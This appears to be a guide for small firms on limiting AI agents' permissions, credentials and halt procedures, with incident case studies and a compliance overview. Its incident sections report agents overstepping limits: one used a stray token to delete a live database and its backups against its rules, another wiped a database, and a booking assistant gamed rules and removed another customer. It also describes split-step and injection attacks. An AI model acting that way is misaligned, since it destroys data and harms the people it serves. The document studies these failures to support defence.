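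A sub-agent should therefore receive only the main agent's permissions that it needs for its part of the job. Some tokens allow this by letting the holder add restrictions before passing the token on. Tallam cites one such scheme, by Prakash, which rejected all 600 attempted attacks in tests and took 0.049 milliseconds to verify a token. Most small firms can't choose their agent's token format, which is another reason to switch sub-agents off if the product allows it.

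Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. An agent allowed to read the customer list and send email can email the list to anyone. Tallam describes an attack that splits a legitimate request into steps that are each harmless but together break the security policy. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. When the firm reviews a permission, it should consider what the agent could do with that permission and its others combined. Where possible, the firm should use separate agents for reading confidential data and for sending information outside the firm.

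Denying the agent an administrator's role blocks the most obvious way for it to change its own permissions, but it might still be able to create a new user, issue itself another key, raise its payment limit or edit its settings file. In the Illumio survey, 26% of respondents were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access without supervision. Revoking access is usually safer than granting it, so a sensible rule is that software may narrow an agent's permissions automatically, but only a person outside the agent's control may widen them.

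### Checks at the moment of action

The accounts system's own settings may be too coarse to enforce the table's narrow permissions. Several recent papers propose putting a separate checker between the agent and its tools. The checker compares each call's tool name and values with written rules, then forwards the call, refuses it or asks a person. *AGENTCAP* (2026), for example, describes a system that forwards each call only after such a check.

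The results are good, at least on benchmarks. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) summarises tests of a system called Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks with planted attacks. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. The agent, which ran on the older model GPT-4o, completed 76.3% of ordinary tasks with Progent and 79.4% without it.

How the checker refuses calls can affect how many tasks agents complete. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), agents without a checker made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something. With the checker, no forbidden call went through. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the checker, 70.9% when it gave feedback on its refusals, and 68.9% when it refused without feedback. The drop with feedback was small enough to be chance. For an office agent, "this supplier isn't on the approved list" is therefore a more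 useful refusal than "access denied".

Checks can also help an agent complete more tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports this result on one benchmark, where small rules about a call's values and the state of the database stopped errors that would have ruined the rest of the task. For the invoice agent, such a rule could refuse a second bill with the same supplier and invoice number.

However, the rules only catch what somebody has written down. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into automatic checks. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, these checks reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero with one model and from 44.1% to zero with another. But attackers still diverted some payments to existing payees, which the benchmark didn't count as successful attacks. The invoice firm's list of saved payees has the same gap, because it stops payments to strangers but not a second payment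 to a real supplier.

False alarms and delays are further drawbacks. In preliminary tests of *OpenClaw PRISM* (2026), the full set of defences blocked 95.5% of attacks but also stopped 13.9% of harmless cases. At that rate, the firm would have to unblock about 8 of its 60 invoices each month. The defences also added delay, mostly from an AI model that scanned some of the requests. Oswal and Cadeddu, whose company builds this kind of control, acknowledge that a checker delays every action and that, if it fails closed, it stops all work when it breaks.

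Choosing the best place for the check involves a compromise, according to Surapani and colleagues. A checker close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass than one close to the accounts system, which may receive only a credential and a request. A small firm shouldn't build either kind from scratch. It can use the accounts system's permissions as the hard limit, and ask the agent's supplier whether the product runs a check outside the model on every call and lets customers limit recipients and amounts.

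### When a service offers only coarse permissions

Many services offer only a few broad choices. Surapani and colleagues point out that a standard OAuth permission to send email says nothing about the recipient or the content. If the accounts system offers only "full access" or "none", the firm still has several options:

- **Reduce what the permission covers.** Full access to a mailbox that contains only invoices is much safer than full access to the manager's mailbox. A separate bank account that holds £3,000 caps the loss at roughly £3,000, provided it has no overdraft.
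- **Use limits elsewhere.** A bank may enforce a daily limit or require two people to release a payment, even if the agent's software can't.
- **Put a small program in between.** The IT provider can write one that holds the broad credential and offers the agent a single function, such as "create a draft bill". This works only if the agent can't read the credential.
- **Let a person carry the data across.** The agent prepares a spreadsheet of bills, and the office manager imports it. The agent then needs no access to the accounts system.
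- **Split the access.** Levelbrook's engineer uses one token for publishing websites and another for changing where domain names point. A bad website is easy to replace, whereas a bad change to a domain can stop the company's email, so neither token can do the other's job.

The spreadsheet is probably the best choice for a firm with 60 invoices a month, since the weekly file import takes a few minutes and anyone can understand it. If none of the options limits the possible damage to what the firm could absorb, the firm should use another service or keep doing the task by hand.

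## Incidents in small organisations and what each control would have changed

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. Both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, published detailed accounts, so the case is well suited to assessing what each control would have changed.

### The PocketOS deletion

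The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in *staging*, a practice copy of the system, when it found a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a *volume*, the storage that holds a database.

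To do that it needed a token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. It sent Railway a single command, and Railway deleted the volume, which held the live data, without asking for confirmation. The whole thing took nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest other copy Crane could restore was three months old.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The next morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS got the firms running again using the three-month-old copy, which left large gaps in their data. Stripe, the payment company, kept billing some newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

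Railway later recovered PocketOS's data, all of it according to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Crane dates the deletion to a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, which makes it 24 April. Some reports say "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday. The length of the outage is less certain, though it was presumably under 30 hours. According to Crane, PocketOS had waited 30 hours for Railway to say whether it could recover the data. The rental firms were already working again by then. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, mentions a "30-hour outage".

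### Where the founder and Railway disagree

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that customers use, and says Railway didn't warn that the token could also delete volumes. Crane also says that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but that this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

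Each is partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works. Only the OAuth option, which is meant for outside applications, has finer limits on what a token may do. A staging-only token would have prevented this deletion. But custom domains usually belong to the live system, and a token for the live environment could probably still have deleted the live volume.

They also differ on the backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site for every customer, and that the deletion only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. Over the weekend, though, Railway couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

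Crane blames both suppliers for failing to prevent the deletion. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and PocketOS's own project rules told the agent not to run them unasked. Crane emphasises the agent's written "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The agent wrote this afterwards, in reply to a question, so it is weak evidence of what caused the action. The agent ran the command despite the rules, which is better evidence for Crane's view that written instructions can't be the only safeguard.

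Abdelwahab emphasises that the agent called an old part of Railway's programming interface that lacked the dashboard's protections. Railway accepted the valid token as it would have from any script. This is a weak defence of Railway, because the dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind. Railway evidently thought people needed that protection but hadn't extended it to programs.

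Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that volumes deleted through the API now also remain recoverable for 48 hours, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of their backups. Railway was in the best position to prevent the loss, since one change protected every customer. PocketOS could have protected itself without waiting for Railway by keeping the token out of the agent's reach and storing a recent backup somewhere else.

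### The same nine seconds with each control

| Control | Effect on the loss | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for the token | Might have prevented it | The owner finds out what the token can do and where the copies are |
| A person able to halt the agent | Too late | None would have helped |
| Rotation every 90 days | Probably none | The replacement would have gone into the same file |
| A short-lived token | Probably prevented it | The token expires before the agent finds it |
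| Permission to change domains only | Prevented it | The hosting company offers such a token |
| An approval gate at Railway | Prevented it | The person reads the request and refuses |
| Separate, recent backups | Limited it | The token can't delete them |
| A 48-hour delay on deletion | Limited it to an interruption | Somebody notices in time |

An owner responsible only for the agent might have missed this token. Even a complete agent register would probably have left it out, because PocketOS hadn't given the token to the agent. An agent that can read files and run commands can use any working credential in those files, so its owner has to search the folders it can open for credentials. The token needs an owner too. Even a diligent owner could have assumed that a token made for domains could only change domains. The safe way to check is to create an empty test volume and see whether the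 token can delete it.

The deletion took nine seconds, so nobody could have halted the agent in time. Turner (2026), in *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents*, reports that only 6% of technology leaders in one survey said their organisation could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. Halting the agent afterwards would still have been sensible. Abdelwahab warns that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and can make things worse while trying to repair it.

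The benefit of a short-lived token depends on how often people use it. Suppose someone at PocketOS changed domains once a week with a token that lasted an hour. The file would have held a working token for 1 hour in 168, or about 0.6% of the time. With 90-day rotation, it would always have held one. A refresh token in the same file would cancel this benefit.

An approval gate in the coding tool would have been less reliable than one at Railway. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers and didn't mention the live system. A tired developer who also thought it was a staging volume would have approved it. Railway knew which environment the volume belonged to and could have displayed that. Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a reply to a text message.

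Backups would have reduced the harm to customers more than any other control. With a daily backup, PocketOS would have lost half a day of bookings on average and one day at most, instead of three months. The backup has to sit in a separate account whose credentials the agent can't read, and somebody has to practise restoring it. A firm with time for only two precautions should probably set up this kind of backup and remove live credentials from any computer where a coding agent works. Removing the credentials makes this kind of accident much less likely, and the backup also covers accidents that nobody has thought of.

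### A developer's database in July

Three months later, a newer model made a similar mistake. Antipov (2026) retells a developer's Reddit post about it in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure.

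The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a *shadow database*, a scratch copy that the software empties and rebuilds, but the agent gave it the address of the live database. The software reset all 22 tables, deleting users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It didn't recreate two of the tables because the instructions for rebuilding the database were outdated and didn't include them. The agent then reported what it had done. The developer restored much of the content from backups and other sources but still had to rebuild parts of the site.

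An approval gate might have failed here because the command's name ends in "diff", short for "difference", which sounds harmless. The danger was in an address later in the line. Antipov relays the advice to require confirmation for this family of commands, which would at least have made the developer look at the command. A read-only login to the live database would have been safer, because it would have blocked the reset whatever the command was called.

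Railway's new delay wouldn't have helped either. It protects a customer who deletes a whole volume, but this agent emptied the tables and left the database in place. A firm that relies on its host's undo feature should check whether it covers changed records as well as deleted storage.

### The gym-booking agent

Someone else's agent can also harm an organisation. On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) commented on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a customer had used to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it couldn't reverse the removal.

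ASD calls this specification gaming, where an agent achieves the literal goal in a way its user didn't intend. ASD advises individuals to have a person review and approve an agent's actions, especially actions that affect other people. In this case, the user would have had to see the step that removed someone else, not just approve "book the Tuesday class".

Naming an owner would have settled who should apologise. Halting the agent or cancelling its login would have prevented further changes but would not have put the other customer back on the list. The gym had the strongest control, because a booking system that enforced the booking window and let customers change only their own bookings would have blocked both actions.

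A small business can check whether its online booking page lets one customer cancel another's booking, even if it has no agent of its own. It can create two customer accounts, make a booking with one and try to cancel it from the other. If the cancellation goes through, the business should get its software supplier to fix the fault, since it can't control which agents its customers use.

### What a two-person firm changed

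Some small firms checked their own agents after reading about PocketOS. In *Pocketos got me thinking about what my agents can actually delete*, posted on the founders' forum Indie Hackers on 12 May, a founder of a two-person business describes one such check. The firm runs five agents, which draft customer emails, research and write content, schedule posts and tidy a small database. Each ran in its own isolated virtual machine, but the founders had copied every key that an agent might one day need into each machine. Three of the five had credentials they didn't need.

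The founders made three changes. They gave each agent its own narrow credential, so the database-cleaning agent could reach only three housekeeping tables. They moved the keys into a vault that issues a short-lived token at the start of each task. They also put every deletion into a queue, which a founder clears twice a day.

The work took a day and a half for a business with $4,180 in monthly revenue. The queue takes about two minutes a day, and the extra step for tokens raised the agents' AI usage costs by about 9%. The audit also exposed a fault. The email agent had been writing to a logging table for two months, and nobody had noticed because the writes succeeded.

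The founders describe the cleaning agent's credential as a "service role" key restricted by row-level rules. On Supabase, the database service they use, service role keys normally bypass those rules. But the founders saw the database refuse a forbidden request, so they may have set up a custom role. A firm that copies the idea should check that its own database refuses such a request before relying on it.

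These costs are useful because small firms rarely publish any. But the post appeared very soon after the changes, so it can't show whether the founders will still read the queue carefully in six months or whether the controls have prevented a loss.

### How often incidents happen

The PocketOS and July cases prove that an agent with broad access can destroy a small organisation's data, and they show which missing limits allowed it. They can't show how often this happens, because people share dramatic stories and few would write about an agent that found an expired token and gave up. Much of the evidence also comes from those involved, who have reputations to protect. Errors in early accounts can persist after corrections. For example, the Indie Hackers post still called the three-month-old copy PocketOS's only way to restore its data.

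A survey could show how many organisations have had a security incident caused by an AI agent. The summary of Livingston (2026), *The AI agent kill switch problem*, puts the share at 41%, but it attributes the figure only to "organizations" and gives no survey, sample or period. The figure shouldn't carry much weight until someone traces it to a published survey.

Other surveys report very different figures. The lowest figure here comes from Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey*, and the highest from Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026), which covers research by the security company Trellix. Three sources report figures between these: Turner's article, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), and Kelly's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (2026).

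| Sponsor | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleport | Infrastructure and security leaders | A confirmed AI-related incident | 35%, with another 24% suspecting one |
| Zenity | Organisations in a Cloud Security Alliance study | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| Gravitee | 900 senior technology leaders in the UK and US | A security or privacy incident related to an agent in the past year | 52% |
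| ServiceNow | Cybersecurity leaders, with the figure for UK firms | An agent-related security incident in the past year | 88% |
| Trellix | 600 security chiefs at companies with over 1,000 employees | An insider incident linked to an agent or other autonomous system in the past year | 95% |

All five sponsors sell products for managing or securing such systems. Differences in what the surveys counted probably explain much of the spread. Help Net Security points out that the 95% includes any linked incident, however minor. Zorz reports that three in four organisations in the Illumio survey had at least one AI security issue or warning sign, but only about a quarter had seen an agent start an action nobody had approved.

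Serious harm is rarer still. SecurityBrief UK reports that in the Cequence survey, where 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, 29% said the incident caused measurable business impact, such as financial loss or exposed data. If the 29% refers only to affected organisations, that is about 19% of the whole sample. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, attributes the same 65% figure to the research firm EMA. Both articles apparently describe the same survey, so they shouldn't count as separate findings.

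Surveys also miss incidents that nobody detects. In Gravitee's results, financial companies had comparatively strong controls and the highest incident rate, 66%. They may attract more attacks or use riskier agents, or they may notice more incidents. A small firm that keeps no logs could honestly report no incidents. Gravitee's figures are also hard to reconcile. According to Turner, 58% of respondents had revoked an agent's access during a live security incident, which is more than the 52% who reported any incident in the past year. The two questions may have covered different periods.

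Even if the 41% figure were well sourced, it would be a poor guide to the risk at a twelve-person firm, because large companies run many more agents. If each agent independently had a 0.53% chance of causing an incident in a year, about 41% of companies with 100 agents would have at least one incident that year, compared with about 1% of firms with two agents. The small firm's risk could be much higher if its agents have broader access or nobody checks them, and none of these surveys measures that.

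## What formal compliance documentation asks of a small organisation

The two-person firm that restricted its agents after reading about PocketOS didn't need a certificate to do so. But customers, insurers and regulators can't watch a firm's agents at work, so they ask for documents such as policies, risk assessments, logs and audit reports.

### Where the demand comes from

A firm that has not agreed to any other requirements is bound only by the law. The EU's main law on AI is the AI Act, and data protection law also applies whenever an agent handles personal data. Official guidance, including the joint guidance of May 2026, is advisory.

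Certification is also voluntary, but a customer can require it in a contract. More often, a large customer sends a small supplier a security questionnaire. Insurers ask similar questions on application forms, and a wrong answer may give an insurer grounds to refuse a claim.

The answers therefore matter even where no law requires the control. If a form asks whether the kitchen-fittings firm cancels a leaver's access within 24 hours, and the office manager usually does it within a week, the right answer is "within a week". A "yes" might win the contract, but it would be false, and the customer could cite it after an incident.

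### Which agents count as high-risk in the EU

The AI Act's duties depend on a firm's role and on what the system is for. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. A firm that has its IT contractor build an agent can therefore be a provider even if it never sells the agent.

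The Act also applies to firms outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. A British firm whose agent drafts bills for its own ledger is probably not covered, but it may be if the agent writes to customers in Ireland.

The heaviest duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as biometrics, education, employment, credit, law enforcement and migration. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe these uses as covering only systems that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

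The invoice agent meets neither test. It enters bills from suppliers, which isn't an Annex III use, and nobody gets hurt if it stops. The same is true of many agents that sort email, book meetings or update stock records. The 2026 amendment to the Act also clarifies that software used only for convenience, efficiency or automation isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

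A small firm can still have a high-risk agent. If the kitchen-fittings firm used one to rank job applicants, or to decide which private customers may pay in instalments, that use would fall within an Annex III area. This would be true even if the director approved each decision, because, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, human involvement alone doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category.

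There is an exemption for systems in an Annex III area that do only minor work. A system needs to meet one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review
- it does preparatory work for an assessment

The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people. Freshfields, another law firm, cites converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow task. An agent that copies applicants' qualifications into a table might therefore be exempt, but one that also scores the applicants wouldn't be.

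Splitting that work between two agents may not help. According to Freshfields, the draft guidelines apply the same approach to agents that work together, and only parts that are truly separable and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose can fall outside the high-risk category. Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes the exemption as narrow. A provider that relies on it must document its reasoning and register the system.

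General-purpose agents are harder to classify. If a supplier markets its agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission's draft treats those uses as part of the agent's purpose. Excluding them only in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent screening CVs.

If the supplier properly excludes such uses, the risk moves to the customer. A firm that uses an ordinary office agent to rank job applicants has changed the agent's intended purpose and may become the provider of a high-risk system, with the provider's much longer list of duties. The supplier wouldn't have to hand over its technical documentation, because it had clearly ruled out that use. The simplest precaution is a line in the agent's charter that forbids using the agent for hiring, credit decisions or anything else in Annex III.

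The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them.

### What a firm must do when it uses a high-risk agent

Suppose the firm does buy an agent that ranks job applicants. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers. Once they apply, the firm must:

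- follow the supplier's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative enough for the purpose
- monitor the agent, and tell the supplier about relevant problems
- suspend use, and inform the supplier and the authorities, if it has reason to think that the agent may present a risk even when used as instructed
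- report a serious incident immediately
- keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them
- tell workers and their representatives before using the agent in the workplace
- tell applicants that the agent is involved in decisions about them

*Serious incidents* include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. For a hiring agent, the most likely example is unlawful discrimination.

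Most of these duties need the same arrangements as the practical controls. Article 26 leaves the firm free to organise its own staff, so the agent's owner can also be the overseer. An owner without the time or power to act would not meet the article's requirements for an overseer.

The firm may need to prepare for the log duty. If the supplier holds the logs and deletes them after 30 days, the firm may not technically control them, but it would struggle to investigate a complaint that arrives in the third month. It should ask for longer retention or a monthly export before it signs the contract.

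Article 14 covers system design, which is the provider's job. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to interrupt a high-risk system through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that stops it in a safe state. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output, and the design must help them stay aware that they may trust it too much.

The Article doesn't specify how fast the stop has to be or mention tokens or sub-agents, which can keep working after someone presses the button. A deployer should therefore run its own halt drill even if the supplier's documents describe a compliant stop function.

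### When the duties apply

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from **2 December 2027** for systems with an Annex III use, such as hiring, and from **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk because of product safety law.

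The main reason was a shortage of technical standards. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, one published in the EU's Official Journal for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a first standard, on quality management for providers, in October 2026, and were still developing the rest.

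Systems in use before the relevant date get further relief, because the duties apply to them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring agent that the firm starts using in mid-2027 could therefore stay outside Article 26 for some time. The firm would be unwise to count on this, because suppliers often update agents, and replacing the underlying AI model might well be a significant change.

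### AI literacy and relief for small firms

Article 4 already applies to every business that uses AI within the Act's reach, including for ordinary office work. The original version, which Koch and Wellbrock describe, required firms to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of *AI literacy*, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. The amended version requires firms to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

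Lawmakers made the change partly because the old duty burdened smaller companies. How much a firm needs to do depends on its people's experience and on how it uses the system. For the invoice agent, an hour of training on prompt injection, false invoices and the halt procedure would be a sensible start for the office manager, the director and the bookkeeper. Article 4 doesn't prescribe a form of record, but a dated note of who attended would help if anyone asked. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

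The amendment's other relief for small firms is less useful to a firm that only buys agents. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendment, lists three main measures:

- small and medium-sized providers may fill in a simplified technical documentation form, which the Commission has to produce
- a provider's quality management system should be in proportion to its size
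- small and medium-sized providers can meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way, unless they have partner or linked companies

All three help providers of high-risk systems. The amendment left Article 26 unchanged, so a twelve-person deployer has the same list of duties as a bank. However, the Commission must consider small firms' needs when it writes guidelines on those duties.

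Small firms get gentler treatment on fines. The maximum fine for a breach of Article 26 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. A firm with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €60,000. National authorities must also take a small firm's economic viability into account.

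### ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and the NIST framework

Apart from laws, three documents often come up in questionnaires and contracts. They differ in scope and in what a firm has to show at the end.

**ISO/IEC 42001**, published in 2023, is an international standard for an *AI management system*, the policies and routines by which an organisation directs its use of AI. An accredited body can certify that a firm meets it. The firm needs a written scope, an AI policy, objectives, a risk assessment and a plan for treating the risks. It also needs an assessment of how its AI could affect people, and a statement explaining which of the standard's listed controls it has adopted. Once the management system is running, the firm must keep evidence of staff competence, internal audits and management reviews.

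Clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 makes top management responsible for assigning roles and authority. The standard's listed controls cover reporting concerns, monitoring AI systems, keeping event logs and using systems as intended. None of them is specifically about a stop switch or an agent's credentials. A firm might add both when it treats its risks, and a good auditor would probably ask about them, but a certificate alone doesn't prove they exist. ISO/IEC 27001, a separate standard on information security, covers access control in much more detail. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also doesn't bring the AI Act's presumption of compliance, which only harmonised standards can give.

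**SOC 2** is an independent accountant's report on the controls at a company that provides services to others. It follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. The company supplies a description of its system, a formal statement about its controls, and evidence such as access lists, change records and incident logs.

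SOC 2's criteria are the most specific of the three on credentials and permissions. Criterion CC6.2 covers authorising users before issuing credentials and removing access when it is no longer authorised. CC6.3 covers changing and removing access according to people's roles, with attention to least privilege and separation of duties. CC7.4 covers responding to security incidents. The criteria are written for systems in general, so a company has to decide how to apply them to agents. It could pass with excellent controls on employees' accounts even if its description of the system leaves out an agent.

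The kitchen-fittings firm will read SOC 2 reports more often than it commissions them, because they cover service providers, such as the companies that supply its agent and accounts software. The office manager should check whether the report covers the product the firm uses, which exceptions the auditor found, and which controls the supplier expects its customers to run. Customers usually have to manage their own users' access, so the firm's agent may still have an administrator's login even if the supplier's report is clean.

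The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is free and voluntary and requires no audit. It groups its recommended outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A firm that follows it would normally keep an inventory of its AI systems, a record of roles, notes on each system's purpose and risks, test results and a plan for dealing with problems.

The framework is unusually direct about stopping AI systems. Outcome Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. Govern 1.7 covers retiring systems safely, and Govern 2.1 covers documented roles. The framework is weaker on credentials. Kurtz and Krawiecka observe that it provides a structure for governance but doesn't list the risks specific to AI identities. NIST's separate project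 on agent identity may eventually fill that gap.

### Audits at one date and over a period

SOC 2 reports come in two types, and a customer may specify in its questionnaire which one it wants. A *Type 1* report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. A *Type 2* report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

Suppose a company has a rule that it revokes an agent's credentials on the day it retires the agent. For a Type 1 report, the auditor might read the procedure on 30 June and look at the settings. For Type 2, the auditor would list the agents retired between January and June and compare the retirement and revocation dates for a sample of them. A company that wrote the procedure on 29 June could pass the Type 1 audit but would have no six-month record for Type 2.

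Even a Type 2 audit relies on samples. Suppose a supplier retired 20 agents and forgot to revoke the credentials of two. An auditor who checks five at random has about a 55% chance of missing both mistakes. A very small firm may have retired only one agent, or none, which leaves the auditor almost nothing to test.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 combines the two approaches. The certifying body first reviews the documents and then checks whether the firm follows them. The certificate lasts three years, and the certifying body normally returns each year for a smaller audit. Between visits, the firm has to catch any lapses through its own checks.

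### Guidance for agents and for small firms

These three documents are older than today's office agents. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* specifically for such agents. It is voluntary and has four parts: limiting the risks before deployment, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. In practice, this means restricting an agent's autonomy, tools and data, deciding where a person must approve an action, and having a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline. The framework also recommends giving agents identities that link them to a responsible person or organisation.

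The Australian Government's guidance on AI agents for its own agencies extends an existing technical standard across an agent's whole life, from clear decision rights at the start to secure decommissioning at the end. Under the guidance, agencies should also secure the tools, logs and data that an agent leaves behind. A small firm could borrow the headings, but the full criteria assume an agency with specialists.

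Official material for small firms is less extensive. In Britain, the government-backed Cyber Essentials scheme is a more manageable starting point for a firm without a security team. It covers five basic technical controls, including control over who has accounts and administrator rights. It isn't about AI, so the firm has to remember to count the agent's accounts as well as its staff's.

### What each document requires

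| Document | Owner | Halt | Credentials | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | A stop function from the provider, and suspension by the deployer if a risk appears | No specific duty for deployers | Use within the supplier's instructions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management assigns roles and authority | No specific stop control | No specific control | Use as intended |
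| SOC 2 | Defined responsibilities and reporting lines | Incident response | Authorise before issue, remove when no longer authorised | Match roles, least privilege and separate duties |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Documented roles | Mechanisms to disengage or deactivate | No list of identity risks | Defined purpose and human oversight |
| Singapore's framework | People accountable for agents | A way to take agents offline | An identity linked to a responsible party | Limits on tools, data and autonomy |

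Only the first row is law, and it doesn't apply to the invoice agent. For that agent, the register, the charter and the drill records would answer many of the questions a customer might ask based on the other rows. They wouldn't be enough for certification, because they leave out requirements such as a company-wide AI policy and internal audits.

### What formal compliance costs

Good cost figures for small firms are scarce. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the European Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. That estimate is a poor guide to costs for a small firm with an ordinary office agent.

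The Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the original proposal estimated that the time users spend on human oversight of a high-risk system would cost them roughly €5,000 to €8,000 a year. For suppliers, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. These estimates predate the final Act and today's agents, so they are a rough guide at best.

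If an hour of staff time costs €35, the users' figure equals about 140 to 230 hours a year, or roughly three to four and a half hours a week. That is a lot for a firm that hires twice a year, and might be reason enough to read the CVs without an agent. For the invoice agent, the only regular work the Act requires is probably the literacy duty, which would take three people an hour each.

Price figures for ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 come largely from auditors and companies that sell compliance software, and they vary with the scope. Before signing up, a firm should get separate quotes for preparation, the audit and each later year, add its own staff time, and work out the extra sales needed to recover the total. In an invented example, a SOC 2 Type 2 report that costs £15,000 in fees and 150 staff hours at £30 an hour comes to £19,500. At a 10% profit margin, the firm would need £195,000 in extra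 sales to recover that.

The firm should also ask what the customer will accept. A customer that sends every supplier the same questionnaire may not need a certificate from a company that sells it cupboard handles. It might accept honest answers, the agent's charter and the software supplier's SOC 2 report.

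## How lightweight controls and formal documentation compare

A customer that accepts an agent's charter instead of a certificate is trusting a record that the firm keeps mainly for its own use. Comparing lightweight controls and formal documentation by the same tests helps show whether that trust is reasonable. No published study seems to compare the two for AI agents, so this comparison relies on how each one works, cost estimates and research into older kinds of computer security.

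A lightweight control is one that a few people can run with existing tools and about a page of records. Such controls overlap with formal documentation. For example, Koch and Wellbrock call their charter and control plan, which are both documents, "deliberately lightweight".

### Six tests

| Test | Lightweight controls | Formal documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing or limiting harm | Direct: a system refuses a request, or a person halts the agent | Indirect: someone has to check that the controls exist |
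| Speed | Immediate for a permission, minutes for a halt | Weeks or months of preparation, no effect during an incident |
| Going out of date | When the agent changes, until the next monthly review | When the agent changes, often until the next annual audit |
| Cost | Hours of staff time | A few hours for a questionnaire, thousands of pounds for some audits |
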